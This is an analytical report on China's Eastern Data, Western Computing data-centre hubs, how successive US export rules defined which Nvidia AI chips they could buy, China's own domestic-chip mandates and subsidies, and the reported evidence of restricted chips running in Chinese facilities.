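# US export controls and domestic AI chips in China's Eastern Data, Western Computing data centres

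## What are the hubs, and which AI chips could they buy after each US rule?

Eastern Data, Western Computing (东数西算) is a Chinese state programme that steers new data centres to eight regions. Four are in the north and west, where power and land are cheaper than on the coast. China approved the last of the eight in February 2022. In October of that year, the United States began to restrict sales to China of the processors used to train and run large AI models, and it has revised the restrictions several times since. The AI chips that a data centre in Guizhou or Inner Mongolia could legally buy have therefore changed from year to year, and sometimes from month to month.

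### The programme and its geography

The idea began in Guizhou, a poor southwestern province with a cool climate and plenty of hydropower. *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan* (Stokols, 2025) traces it to 2011, when a provincial leader proposed a new district at Gui'an, where Tencent, Huawei and Apple later put data centres. In December 2020 four central agencies proposed a national version, and in May 2021 they issued an implementation plan. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning body, then announced the eight hubs in two batches. It announced the four in the north and west in December 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China plans four more data center mega clusters*, and the other four in February 2022, when the State Council published the full list on its website.

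Each hub contains one or two clusters, the districts where the data centres are built. The technology site BestHub names all ten clusters, and its list agrees with the six that Huld's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* lists from the February 2022 approvals.

| Hub | Cluster | Where it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Hebei, northwest of Beijing |
| Yangtze River Delta | Delta demonstration zone; Wuhu | Shanghai, Suzhou and Jiaxing; Anhui |
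| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Northern Guangdong |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Chengdu; Chongqing |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Near Hohhot |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Near Guiyang |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Eastern Gansu |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Edge of the Tengger Desert |

Xinjiang and Qinghai are not among the eight hubs, although they are often mentioned in connection with them. Both have sun, wind and empty land, and Xinjiang joined a rush to build AI computing parks.

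The case for moving west rested on power, land and climate. In 2022 the east had about 80% of China's computing and the west about 70% of its renewable energy, according to ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, a sceptical study from a newsletter on Chinese technology. Cold air also reduces the electricity needed for cooling. Zhongwei's average annual temperature is 8.8°C, according to Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022). The approvals asked for data centres to draw less than 1.25 times the power used by their computers alone. In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, operators can use outside air for cooling for nearly ten months of the year and pay as little as 0.35 yuan (about 5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026).

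In 2021, planners wanted Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia to take on work that could wait: background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup. Data centres for such work needed disks and ordinary server processors, but few accelerators. Work that needed a quick response would stay near the eastern cities, and Huld's summary of the official documents puts AI in that group, alongside finance and remote medicine. The planners did not have large AI models in mind, and ChatGPT appeared nine months after the February 2022 approvals. Even in October 2023, the national computing plan set a target of 35% for AI's share of total computing by 2025, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

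*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) found that many western sites still concentrated on storage and general-purpose computing. ChinaTalk cites a March 2026 report with the same finding from a newspaper under China's industry ministry.

Training a large model suits a remote site because the job runs for weeks and no user is waiting for an answer. Qingyang had no large server halls when it won its designation in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had more than 110,000 petaflops of computing capacity, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), and local plans called for over 200,000 by the end of 2026. Inner Mongolia reached 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, nearly four times its level less than two years earlier. The eight hubs together held more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity in March 2026.

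The eight hubs in that last figure include the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so their share could be high even if most of the chips are within reach of an eastern city. In a ranking of provinces that ChinaTalk takes from a state research institute's 2025 data, Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu come first, and only two of the four remote hubs, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, are in the top ten.

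Cheap power also matters less for AI than the programme's founders assumed. The NDRC argued that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs, but those exclude the building and the chips. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimates that electricity makes up about 5% of a 400-megawatt AI facility's total cost over three years. If that is roughly right, a western hub's success with AI depends much more on which accelerators it can get than on what it pays for wind power.

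### How the US rules measure a chip

Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An accelerator does many thousands of these operations at once, far more than an ordinary processor. Developers spread a large model over hundreds or thousands of accelerators, which constantly pass results to one another, so a slow link between chips can delay the whole job. A chip running a model to answer users' questions also spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. Over the years, US officials have written rules covering calculation speed, the links between chips and memory speed.

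Their main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, take the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second and multiply by the bit length of each operation, that is, by how many binary digits each number occupies:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia rates its A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100 performs about 989 trillion, for a TPP of about 15,800. Using 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the H100's speed but halves the bit length, so its TPP barely changes. The rules exclude the higher speeds manufacturers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

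An H100-equivalent is an amount of computing power equal, on paper, to one H100. Analysts use the unit to add up different chips, and it does not imply that any H100s are present. The research group Epoch AI, for example, puts Huawei's campus at Horinger at 141,000 H100-equivalents, which it calculates from the buildings' reported capacity for Huawei's own chips and the share of racks in use in the area. An H100 does almost exactly one petaflop of 16-bit arithmetic, so Chinese capacity figures in petaflops are easy to convert if the precision is known. People's Daily reported 110,000 petaflops for Qingyang without specifying the precision. That would be about 110,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits and about half that at 8 bits.

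The Nvidia chips in question compare as follows, on the company's published ratings for its main data-centre versions.

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | On legal sale to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Until autumn 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Until autumn 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Not since the October 2022 rule |
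| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Until autumn 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Until April 2025; then by licence |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | By licence since January 2026 |

### From the A100 to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released its first rule on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for any chip that both scored 4,800 or more on the measure BIS later renamed TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, the threshold set out in Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). BIS would presume against granting the licence. The A100 met both conditions, with a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and the H100 far exceeded both thresholds.

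Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip link slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Its TPP of 4,992 was still above the 4,800 line, and it was legal only because its link speed was below the rule's limit. The H800 was an H100 with a similarly slowed link. For about a year, a Chinese data centre could lawfully buy a chip with the H100's full TPP. The slower link was a real handicap in training across many chips, but it hardly kept China from advanced AI computing.

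In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of interconnect speed, so a data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data with other chips. This stopped sales of the A800 and H800 to China. CSET pointed out that the new criteria also covered many weaker data-centre chips and some powerful gaming chips.

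The same rule added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Officials worried that buyers would assemble many small chips into the equal of one restricted chip, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained, and small chips that are good enough for this tend to have a high density. The lower tier of the control, as Export Compliance Daily set it out, covered chips with:

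- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The upper tier included chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The rule took effect on 16 November 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls just within these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its large die, about 814 square millimetres, keeps its density to about 2.9, so it passes the second test too. It has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. But the 2023 rule set no limit on memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, so it is much better at running finished models than one would expect from its TPP. After November 2023, hubs had lost their best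 legal options for training frontier models but still had a decent one for serving chatbots.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator's logic, and widened the controls on chipmaking equipment. China needs both to make its own accelerators. The rule did not ban any more Nvidia chips, and the H20 remained legal with its HBM already inside, but Chinese designers such as Huawei had to find the memory elsewhere.

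US policy changed repeatedly the following year. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In April the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, citing its memory speed among other reasons, and sales stopped. In July Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of the resulting revenue. Neither the H20's TPP nor the published thresholds changed during this period, so an operator planning a data hall in Zhongwei could have correctly concluded in March that the H20 needed no licence, only for it to need one by mid-April.

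President Trump announced a larger reversal in December 2025, when he said the United States would allow sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. Officials now consider applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's, and a memory speed of about 4,800 gigabytes per second.

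The conditions for a licence are strict. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment on US soil, and chips sent to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial. The applicant must also describe how the receiving data centre will screen its customers, and must list remote users from China and seven other places. That last condition directly affects the hubs because many of their operators earn their income by renting out machines. In practice, a licence has not been enough. Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China, and Beijing has held back approval for a large consignment.

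### Computing rented abroad

All of these rules governed where a chip went, so a Chinese company could still rent time on restricted chips in, say, Malaysia, and many did. An interim final rule that aims to stop this came into force on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, as BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) shows.

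The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the site will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. For comparison, Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

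Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies across "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources and balance their workloads over a network, so splitting work among them does not avoid it. The control also covers chips already sold if their owner later uses them to serve Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters now also need a licence for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The law firm calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so parts of the rule may change.

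Rented capacity supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms, according to an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research reported in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that rented capacity would reach about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. To keep even one million within the new limit, Chinese firms would need to spread them over about 1,300 unconnected data centres.

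Some of that demand may now return to China, and the western hubs look like a natural place for the training jobs. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects fierce competition for domestic capacity. He thinks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have an advantage because they invested earlier, while start-ups such as Moonshot would have to rent from their rivals. In an early sign that demand may be shifting, bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

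The day after Tencent warned that the curbs would slow its next model, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centres. If Alibaba expected to replace foreign capacity with data centres in Ulanqab, it would presumably be raising that target. Wu's remark suggests a shortage of chips, which a hub's spare land and cheap wind power cannot make up for on their own.

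## What have Chinese authorities told data centres to install?

Chinese authorities have increasingly determined which chips a hub may install, on top of the US rules that determine which foreign chips it can legally be sold. They first encouraged the use of domestic hardware in general terms, then added local quotas and subsidies, and by late 2025 had reportedly barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that had received state money. The published documents are fairly mild, and almost everything known about the strict orders comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

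| Date | Measure | Issuer | Who it covers | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2021 | Promote wide use of server chips and "independent innovation" | Four central agencies | The hubs, with no quota | Published text |
| December 2023 | Core technologies "basically safe and reliable" by end of 2025 | Five central agencies | The national computing network | Official summary |
| March 2024 | Over 50% domestic chips by 2025 | Twelve Shanghai departments | New AI centres in Shanghai | Published plan |
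| March 2025 | Over 70% "independent and controllable" computing by 2027 | Shanghai's economy commission | All AI computing in the city | Published text |
| Mid-2025 | Over 50% domestic chips nationwide | Not identified | All data centres, or only publicly owned ones | Unnamed sources |
| By November 2025 | Power bills cut by up to half | Local governments | Large centres using domestic chips | Press report |
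| Autumn 2025 | Domestic AI chips only | Not identified | New projects with any state money | Two unnamed sources |
| June 2026 | At least 80% domestic technology | Drafted under the NDRC | A planned national network | Unnamed sources |
| By November 2026 | Approval withheld for about 600,000 H200s | Beijing; agency not identified | One consignment | Press report |

### Encouragement without a quota

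The agencies that designed the hubs wanted Chinese hardware in them from the start. Their 2021 implementation plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, called for large-scale use of server chips, operating systems and databases to achieve breakthroughs in core technology. It set no quota and did not bar foreign products. The agencies were probably thinking mainly of ordinary processors, since they expected the western hubs to handle storage and offline work.

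The 2021 plan also listed "secure and reliable" (安全可靠) among its principles, but it used the phrase for protecting networks, cloud platforms and personal data. In December 2023 five agencies, including the NDRC, applied similar words to the technology itself, saying that "key and core technologies should be basically safe and reliable" by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). The agencies very likely had foreign suppliers in mind, since the US had already imposed two rounds of chip controls. They set a figure for the hubs' share of new computing power (more than 60%), but Xinhua's summary has no figure for domestic chips. An official of the National Data Administration explained the policy in an interview that a local government in Inner Mongolia reposted as *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024). On security, the official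 discussed cyberattack exercises, test sites and safeguards over a facility's lifetime, but did not mention where chips should come from.

The same official named AI training and inference (running a finished model) among the jobs that should move west. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other bodies, had already called for more AI computing centres in the western hubs. It encouraged domestic components for storage machines, but its passage on expanding the supply of computing does not mention where AI chips should come from. At the start of 2024, a data centre in Guizhou therefore had official encouragement to install AI chips, and nothing in these documents stopped it from buying them from Nvidia.

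### Shanghai's quota

Shanghai, part of the Yangtze River Delta hub, was more specific. In March 2024 its communications administration and 11 other departments set a target for newly built AI centres to use more than 50% domestic computing chips and more than 50% domestic storage by 2025, according to SMM (2024), a metals-market information service.

The city's economy and informatization commission went further a year later in *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027 年）* (2025). It set a target of 200 exaflops of AI computing in Shanghai by 2027, with more than 70% "independent and controllable" (自主可控), the usual official term for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. The 2024 target covered only new centres, but this one applies to the city's total, so Nvidia machines already in service make it harder to meet. If Shanghai hits both numbers exactly, foreign chips can supply at most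 60 exaflops, or roughly 60,000 H100-equivalents if the city counts at 16-bit precision.

In July 2025 the commission added subsidies in *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025). Builders of "independent" AI computing facilities can receive construction support of up to 10%. Companies that rent AI computing can get up to 30% of the rent back from the city, with no stated condition on whose chips they use.

Around the same time, the South China Morning Post reported that Shanghai's 50% quota had become mandatory across the country. I would not treat a national quota as established. The claim came from one unnamed adviser to the data-centre industry, according to PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators to source more than half their chips at home*. PC Gamer describes a rule for operators nationwide, whereas OODA Loop's *China mandates domestic firms source 50% of chips from Chinese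 producers* describes one for publicly owned data-centre companies, which would leave out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Neither article names the agency responsible.

A half-and-half rule would also be awkward to follow. Nvidia chips use the company's CUDA software, while Huawei's use CANN, and data centres were already having trouble combining the two, according to PC Gamer. An operator with equal numbers of each chip may in practice have two smaller clusters, neither of which can run a training job that needs all the chips.

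### Cheaper power for domestic chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments had increased subsidies that cut the power bills of some large data centres by up to half. Data centres running Nvidia or other foreign chips do not qualify. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips* names Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, three of the four remote hubs, as places offering the subsidies.

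The provinces acted after technology companies complained to regulators that chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, were more expensive to run because most of them use more electricity for the same work. Many of these companies had not switched to Chinese chips by choice. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) reports that Beijing had banned certain Nvidia chips in September, although Reuters wrote only that China, citing security concerns, had "discouraged" its technology giants from buying advanced Nvidia chips.

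Halving the price of power exactly offsets the added electricity cost of a chip that uses twice as much. If electricity is about 5% of a large AI facility's cost over three years, as ChinaTalk estimated, a subsidy that halves the bill saves about 2.5% of the total. That seems too little to persuade a company to switch if it wants Nvidia chips and can get them, though it does help one that has already had to switch.

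Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) is more positive about the policy. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them into one system, which then draws more power. Cheap electricity lets its engineers worry less about power limits than Nvidia's engineers have to. On this view, the wind farms of Gansu and Inner Mongolia benefit a data centre full of Huawei chips more than one full of Nvidia chips. But Trivium expects the full benefit only when China solves its chip supply problems.

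### The ban in state-funded projects

The strictest measure came to light on 5 November 2025. Chinese authorities had issued guidance that new data-centre projects with any state funding must use only domestic AI chips, two unnamed sources said in Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). What happened to a project already under way depended on its progress:

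- If it was less than 30% complete, the operator had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them.
- If it was further along, regulators would decide case by case.

The guidance covered Nvidia's H20, H200 and B200. US rules barred the H200 and B200 at the time, but buyers could find them on the grey market. By including them, the regulators in effect acknowledged that state-funded projects might have restricted chips or be planning to get them.

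One of the sources described a data centre in a northwestern province that had planned to use Nvidia chips. A private technology company was developing it with some state funding. The company put the project on hold before construction began, rather than ordering Huawei chips. The source did not name the province. It could be Gansu or Ningxia, which have hubs, or Xinjiang or Qinghai, which do not.

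The sources did not identify the regulators behind the order, and it was unclear whether the order applied nationwide or only in some provinces. The NDRC and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, did not respond to Reuters' questions. A week later, Tao was more definite than Reuters' sources, writing that any data centre with government support must use only domestic chips. Reuters' account is detailed enough to take seriously, but the case-by-case clause gives regulators a lot of discretion, and nobody outside government knows how they have used it.

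### Why "any state money" covers so much

Most Chinese data centres have had some state help with construction, according to Reuters, although it could not establish how many fall under the guidance. A small public contribution can bring a large project under the rule. By the end of June 2024, the government had put 43.5 billion yuan ($6.1 billion) directly into the eight hubs, and this had drawn in more than 200 billion yuan from other investors, Che reported in the South China Morning Post. Direct government money was therefore no more than about 18% of the total. A rule triggered by any state money could cover nearly all of this investment, much of which might fall outside a rule limited to majority state-funded projects.

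Estimates of total state spending vary widely. Reuters' review of government tenders found more than $100 billion for AI data-centre projects since 2021. w.media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* (2025) cites an earlier Reuters review of procurement documents, which found 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) in 2024 and 2.4 billion yuan in 2023. The two reviews must have counted different things, and neither gives the share of data centres that received public money.

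It is also unclear what counts as state money. A construction grant like Shanghai's presumably does, but an electricity discount or an investment by a state-owned telecoms company from its own revenue might not. The answer matters a great deal to Alibaba and ByteDance, which can pay for a building themselves but may still want the local government's electricity discount.

### A national network and a blocked shipment

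In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Beijing was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NDRC is leading the work and aims to connect the country's scattered facilities by 2028. State firms including China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites, as Capacity, a telecoms publication, also reported. Local suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips.

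China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 includes a national computing network and further work on Eastern Data, Western Computing, according to People's Daily. The budget and the 80% figure, however, come from a draft that unnamed sources described to Bloomberg.

The 80% figure is looser than the rule reported seven months earlier, which allowed no foreign AI chips in new state-funded projects. This may be because the figure covers all the core technology, so the foreign 20% could be something other than AI chips. Or the drafters may have doubted that Chinese factories could supply everything. Chip buyers had reason for doubt by November 2026, when SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was running at 98% of capacity and customers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips, according to Kok and colleagues.

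Even so, Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report of 5 November 2026 that Kok and colleagues cite. An H200 performs about one petaflop of 16-bit arithmetic, so these chips would supply nearly 600 exaflops. That is about three quarters of the 788 exaflops that Tao gives for all of China in June 2025, and more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger.

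US rules explain the earlier gaps in legal supply, but Washington now licenses H200 sales, and Beijing kept this consignment out. It is therefore hard to attribute the lack of Nvidia chips in the hubs to US rules alone. US policy still matters because more powerful chips such as the B200 remain off limits, and because four years of changing controls gave Beijing good reason to distrust American suppliers. But any estimate of how US controls affected H200 supply in 2026 needs to exclude the effect of China's own restrictions.

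### How much of the market Nvidia has lost

Nvidia told Reuters in late 2025 that its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero, from 95% in 2022. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate of 55% for 2025 from Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research. The figures probably differ partly because they cover different periods. Nvidia was describing its position in November, after the US had interrupted H20 sales and China had told companies to stop buying, while Wang's figure covers the whole year, including the months when the H20 sold freely. Wang may also be counting chips that reached China through other channels. Reporting a share of zero also helped Nvidia's case as it lobbied Washington to let it sell more.

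Wang's estimate leaves 45% for all other suppliers, including Huawei, Cambricon, smaller Chinese designers and AMD. It is unclear whether the estimate measures revenue or the number of chips, and the two could differ considerably because chip prices vary so much. In November 2026 Wang still expected Chinese chipmakers to have "a huge gap to fill" if Nvidia stopped supplying the H20 and H200. Shares of sales are also a poor guide to what is already running in the hubs, where chips bought in 2022 or 2023 may still be in use.

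### Confidence or a captive market?

These measures may mean that Beijing now thinks Chinese chips are good enough. Reuters judged that some already rivalled some of Nvidia's products, and the government has shown off a data centre that runs entirely on domestic chips. Beijing would probably not have refused 600,000 H200s if it expected its AI companies to fail without Nvidia.

The other interpretation is that Beijing is forcing companies to buy chips they would not choose. Regulators would not have needed to order operators to remove Nvidia's chips if they had preferred Huawei's. Developers were reluctant to give up Nvidia's software, technology companies complained about running costs, and local governments had to subsidise the electricity.

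The evidence that buyers are reluctant is stronger, at least for 2025, but it does not show that the policy is a mistake. Software for Ascend chips improves as more people use it, but no single operator wants to go first. If Beijing makes many operators switch together, the chips could improve enough that companies later choose them freely. Reuters pointed out that the policy could also leave Chinese AI developers further behind American ones in the meantime. A good test would be what private companies install when they receive no state money and can buy Nvidia chips, but few will have that choice while Washington limits those sales and Beijing blocks shipments.

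## Are restricted Nvidia chips running in these data centres?

Some restricted Nvidia chips are running in China, and at least a few are in hub regions. Nobody has published proof of a large cluster of them in the western hubs. The most famous case, a plan for 115,000 chips in the desert, involves two provinces without a hub. The best-documented case is a small installation in Shanghai.

News reports often blur four kinds of evidence, which run from weakest to strongest as follows:

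- An approved plan: a local government has let a company build a data centre, and the paperwork names the chips the company hopes to use.
- A tender: a buyer has invited bids, but no seller has yet promised anything.
- A contract: a seller has agreed to deliver the chips, though it may fail to.
- A chip seen or documented on site: a witness, or a record such as a serial number, places a particular machine at a particular data centre.

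A statement by an unnamed official does not fit on this scale. It may rest on excellent intelligence, but outsiders cannot check it.

| Case | Chips | Best public evidence | Inside a hub? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xinjiang and Qinghai, July 2025 | 115,000 H100s and H200s | Approved plans, a few tenders | No |
| DeepSeek, February 2026 | Blackwells, number undisclosed | Unnamed US official | In the Inner Mongolia hub region; exact site undisclosed |
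| Blacklisted university, October 2026 | H200s | Purchase records | Not a hub data centre |
| Projects worth 23 billion yuan, November 2026 | H100s, H200s and H800s | Everything from plans to working machines | One in Gansu, a hub province; city not named |
| Shanghai, November 2026 | A GB300 rack, a GB200 server, 32 H200 servers | Documented on site | In the Yangtze River Delta hub region; district not reported |

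### Chips that arrived legally

A Chinese data centre may have bought its Nvidia chips before the United States restricted them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates, mostly from Epoch AI's data, that Chinese customers legally bought about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. Together with some AMD chips, these have the computing power of about 460,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide but made the other three for China.

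A chip's model name is therefore an important clue to whether it was bought lawfully. An H800 in Guizhou could easily be a lawful purchase from 2023. An H100 is much less likely to be one, and Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, have needed a US licence for export to China from the start.

### The 115,000 chips planned for the desert

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported in *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* that Chinese companies aimed to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in the country's western deserts. Its reporters had analysed investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, and had visited Yiwu County in Xinjiang, where construction was under way.

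Accounts of the investigation give the number of data centres as either 36 or 39. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. The figure of 36 probably comes from Bloomberg's phrase "some three dozen".

About 70% of the planned computing power was meant for a single state-backed compound. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* places the compound in Yiwu County and estimates its share at about 80,500 chips. Nyocor, a Tianjin energy company, planned one of the larger projects elsewhere, with 625 servers containing about 5,000 H100s, and would start with 250 of the servers. Bloomberg estimated that all 39 projects would need more than 14,000 servers, costing billions of dollars on the black market.

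Most of this was still only planned. By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services. Such a tender suggests there may be a customer, but it is not an order for chips. According to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, an employee of an investment firm in Yiwu told Bloomberg that start-ups including DeepSeek were interested in the project. Despite that headline, Bloomberg found no evidence that China had gathered 115,000 restricted chips or could do so, or that smaller numbers had gone to centralised sites. The documents did not explain where the chips would come from.

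US officials also had doubts. Bloomberg spoke to more than ten people, including US investigators and participants in China's black market. None of those familiar with the US investigations had heard of the Xinjiang projects. They believed that restricted chips were in China, but knew of no smuggling network that could obtain more than 100,000 and send them to one place. Two former senior Biden administration officials put the number of restricted Nvidia chips in China at about 25,000, less than a quarter of what the plans required. One said this would fill only one medium-sized data centre and was no cause for concern.

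Nvidia replied that a company asking online for restricted chips is a long way from having a working data centre, which needs extensive engineering support. It added that it does not service or repair restricted products and that Huawei's chips were available locally anyway. Nvidia had an obvious interest in playing down smuggling, but its point about support is sound. Tom's Hardware pointed out that operators usually rely on Nvidia's specialists when they connect thousands of its chips. A compound with 80,500 chips would be hard to manage without them.

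Xinjiang already had some AI computing. According to official statements, a data centre there has 24,000 petaflops of computing power, which users in Chongqing, a hub city, can access remotely. Bloomberg equated this to about 12,000 Nvidia H100s, a conversion that works only for 8-bit arithmetic. The comparison does not mean the data centre contains Nvidia chips.

### DeepSeek and Inner Mongolia

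The claim most relevant to a western hub is that DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, was developing a model on smuggled Blackwell chips. The Information reported this in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, and said that smugglers had brought the chips in through countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the report.

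On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells and that the chips were "likely clustered" at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised "expansive use of export controls" but did not address the chips. In 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily, DeepSeek's position was that it trained its models on Chinese chips and weaker Nvidia ones.

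The official would not say how the US government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Reuters also did not report how many chips there were or which city they were in. The city matters because Inner Mongolia has large data centres outside its designated cluster at Horinger, including in Ulanqab. If the official was right, restricted chips were running in a hub region, but not necessarily in the cluster.

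The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips from the model before releasing it. That may be true, so a lack of such traces would not count against the claim. I give the claim some weight because a government with access to intelligence made it and an earlier news report pointed the same way. However, the two accounts may share a source, and the official used the word "likely" about the location, the detail that matters most for the hubs.

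Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the story showed the danger of exporting any AI chips to China. Saif Khan, another former council official, concluded that a company relying on smuggled Blackwells must be very short of Chinese chips, so approving H200 exports would be "a lifeline".

### Purchases on paper

The broadest evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. The projects and equipment deals in these documents specified H100s, H200s and H800s and were worth more than 23 billion yuan (over $3 billion), according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars.

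This total mixes planned investments, signed contracts and completed installations, and it includes buildings and power systems as well as chips. It therefore measures demand for Nvidia hardware and is only a loose upper limit on what these customers have received. Reuters found some customers already operating restricted processors but gave no separate total for them.

The projects ran from coastal technology centres to remote western provinces, and the buyers included universities, regional computing centres and ventures with local-government backing. Gansu is the only province Reuters named. A converted commercial site there was due to receive thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but Reuters could not tell whether they had arrived. Since Reuters did not name the city, the site could be inside or outside Gansu's cluster at Qingyang.

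Local governments' backing is surprising, given the reported ban on foreign AI chips in new state-funded projects. The ban may not have covered the projects they backed, or local officials may have ignored it.

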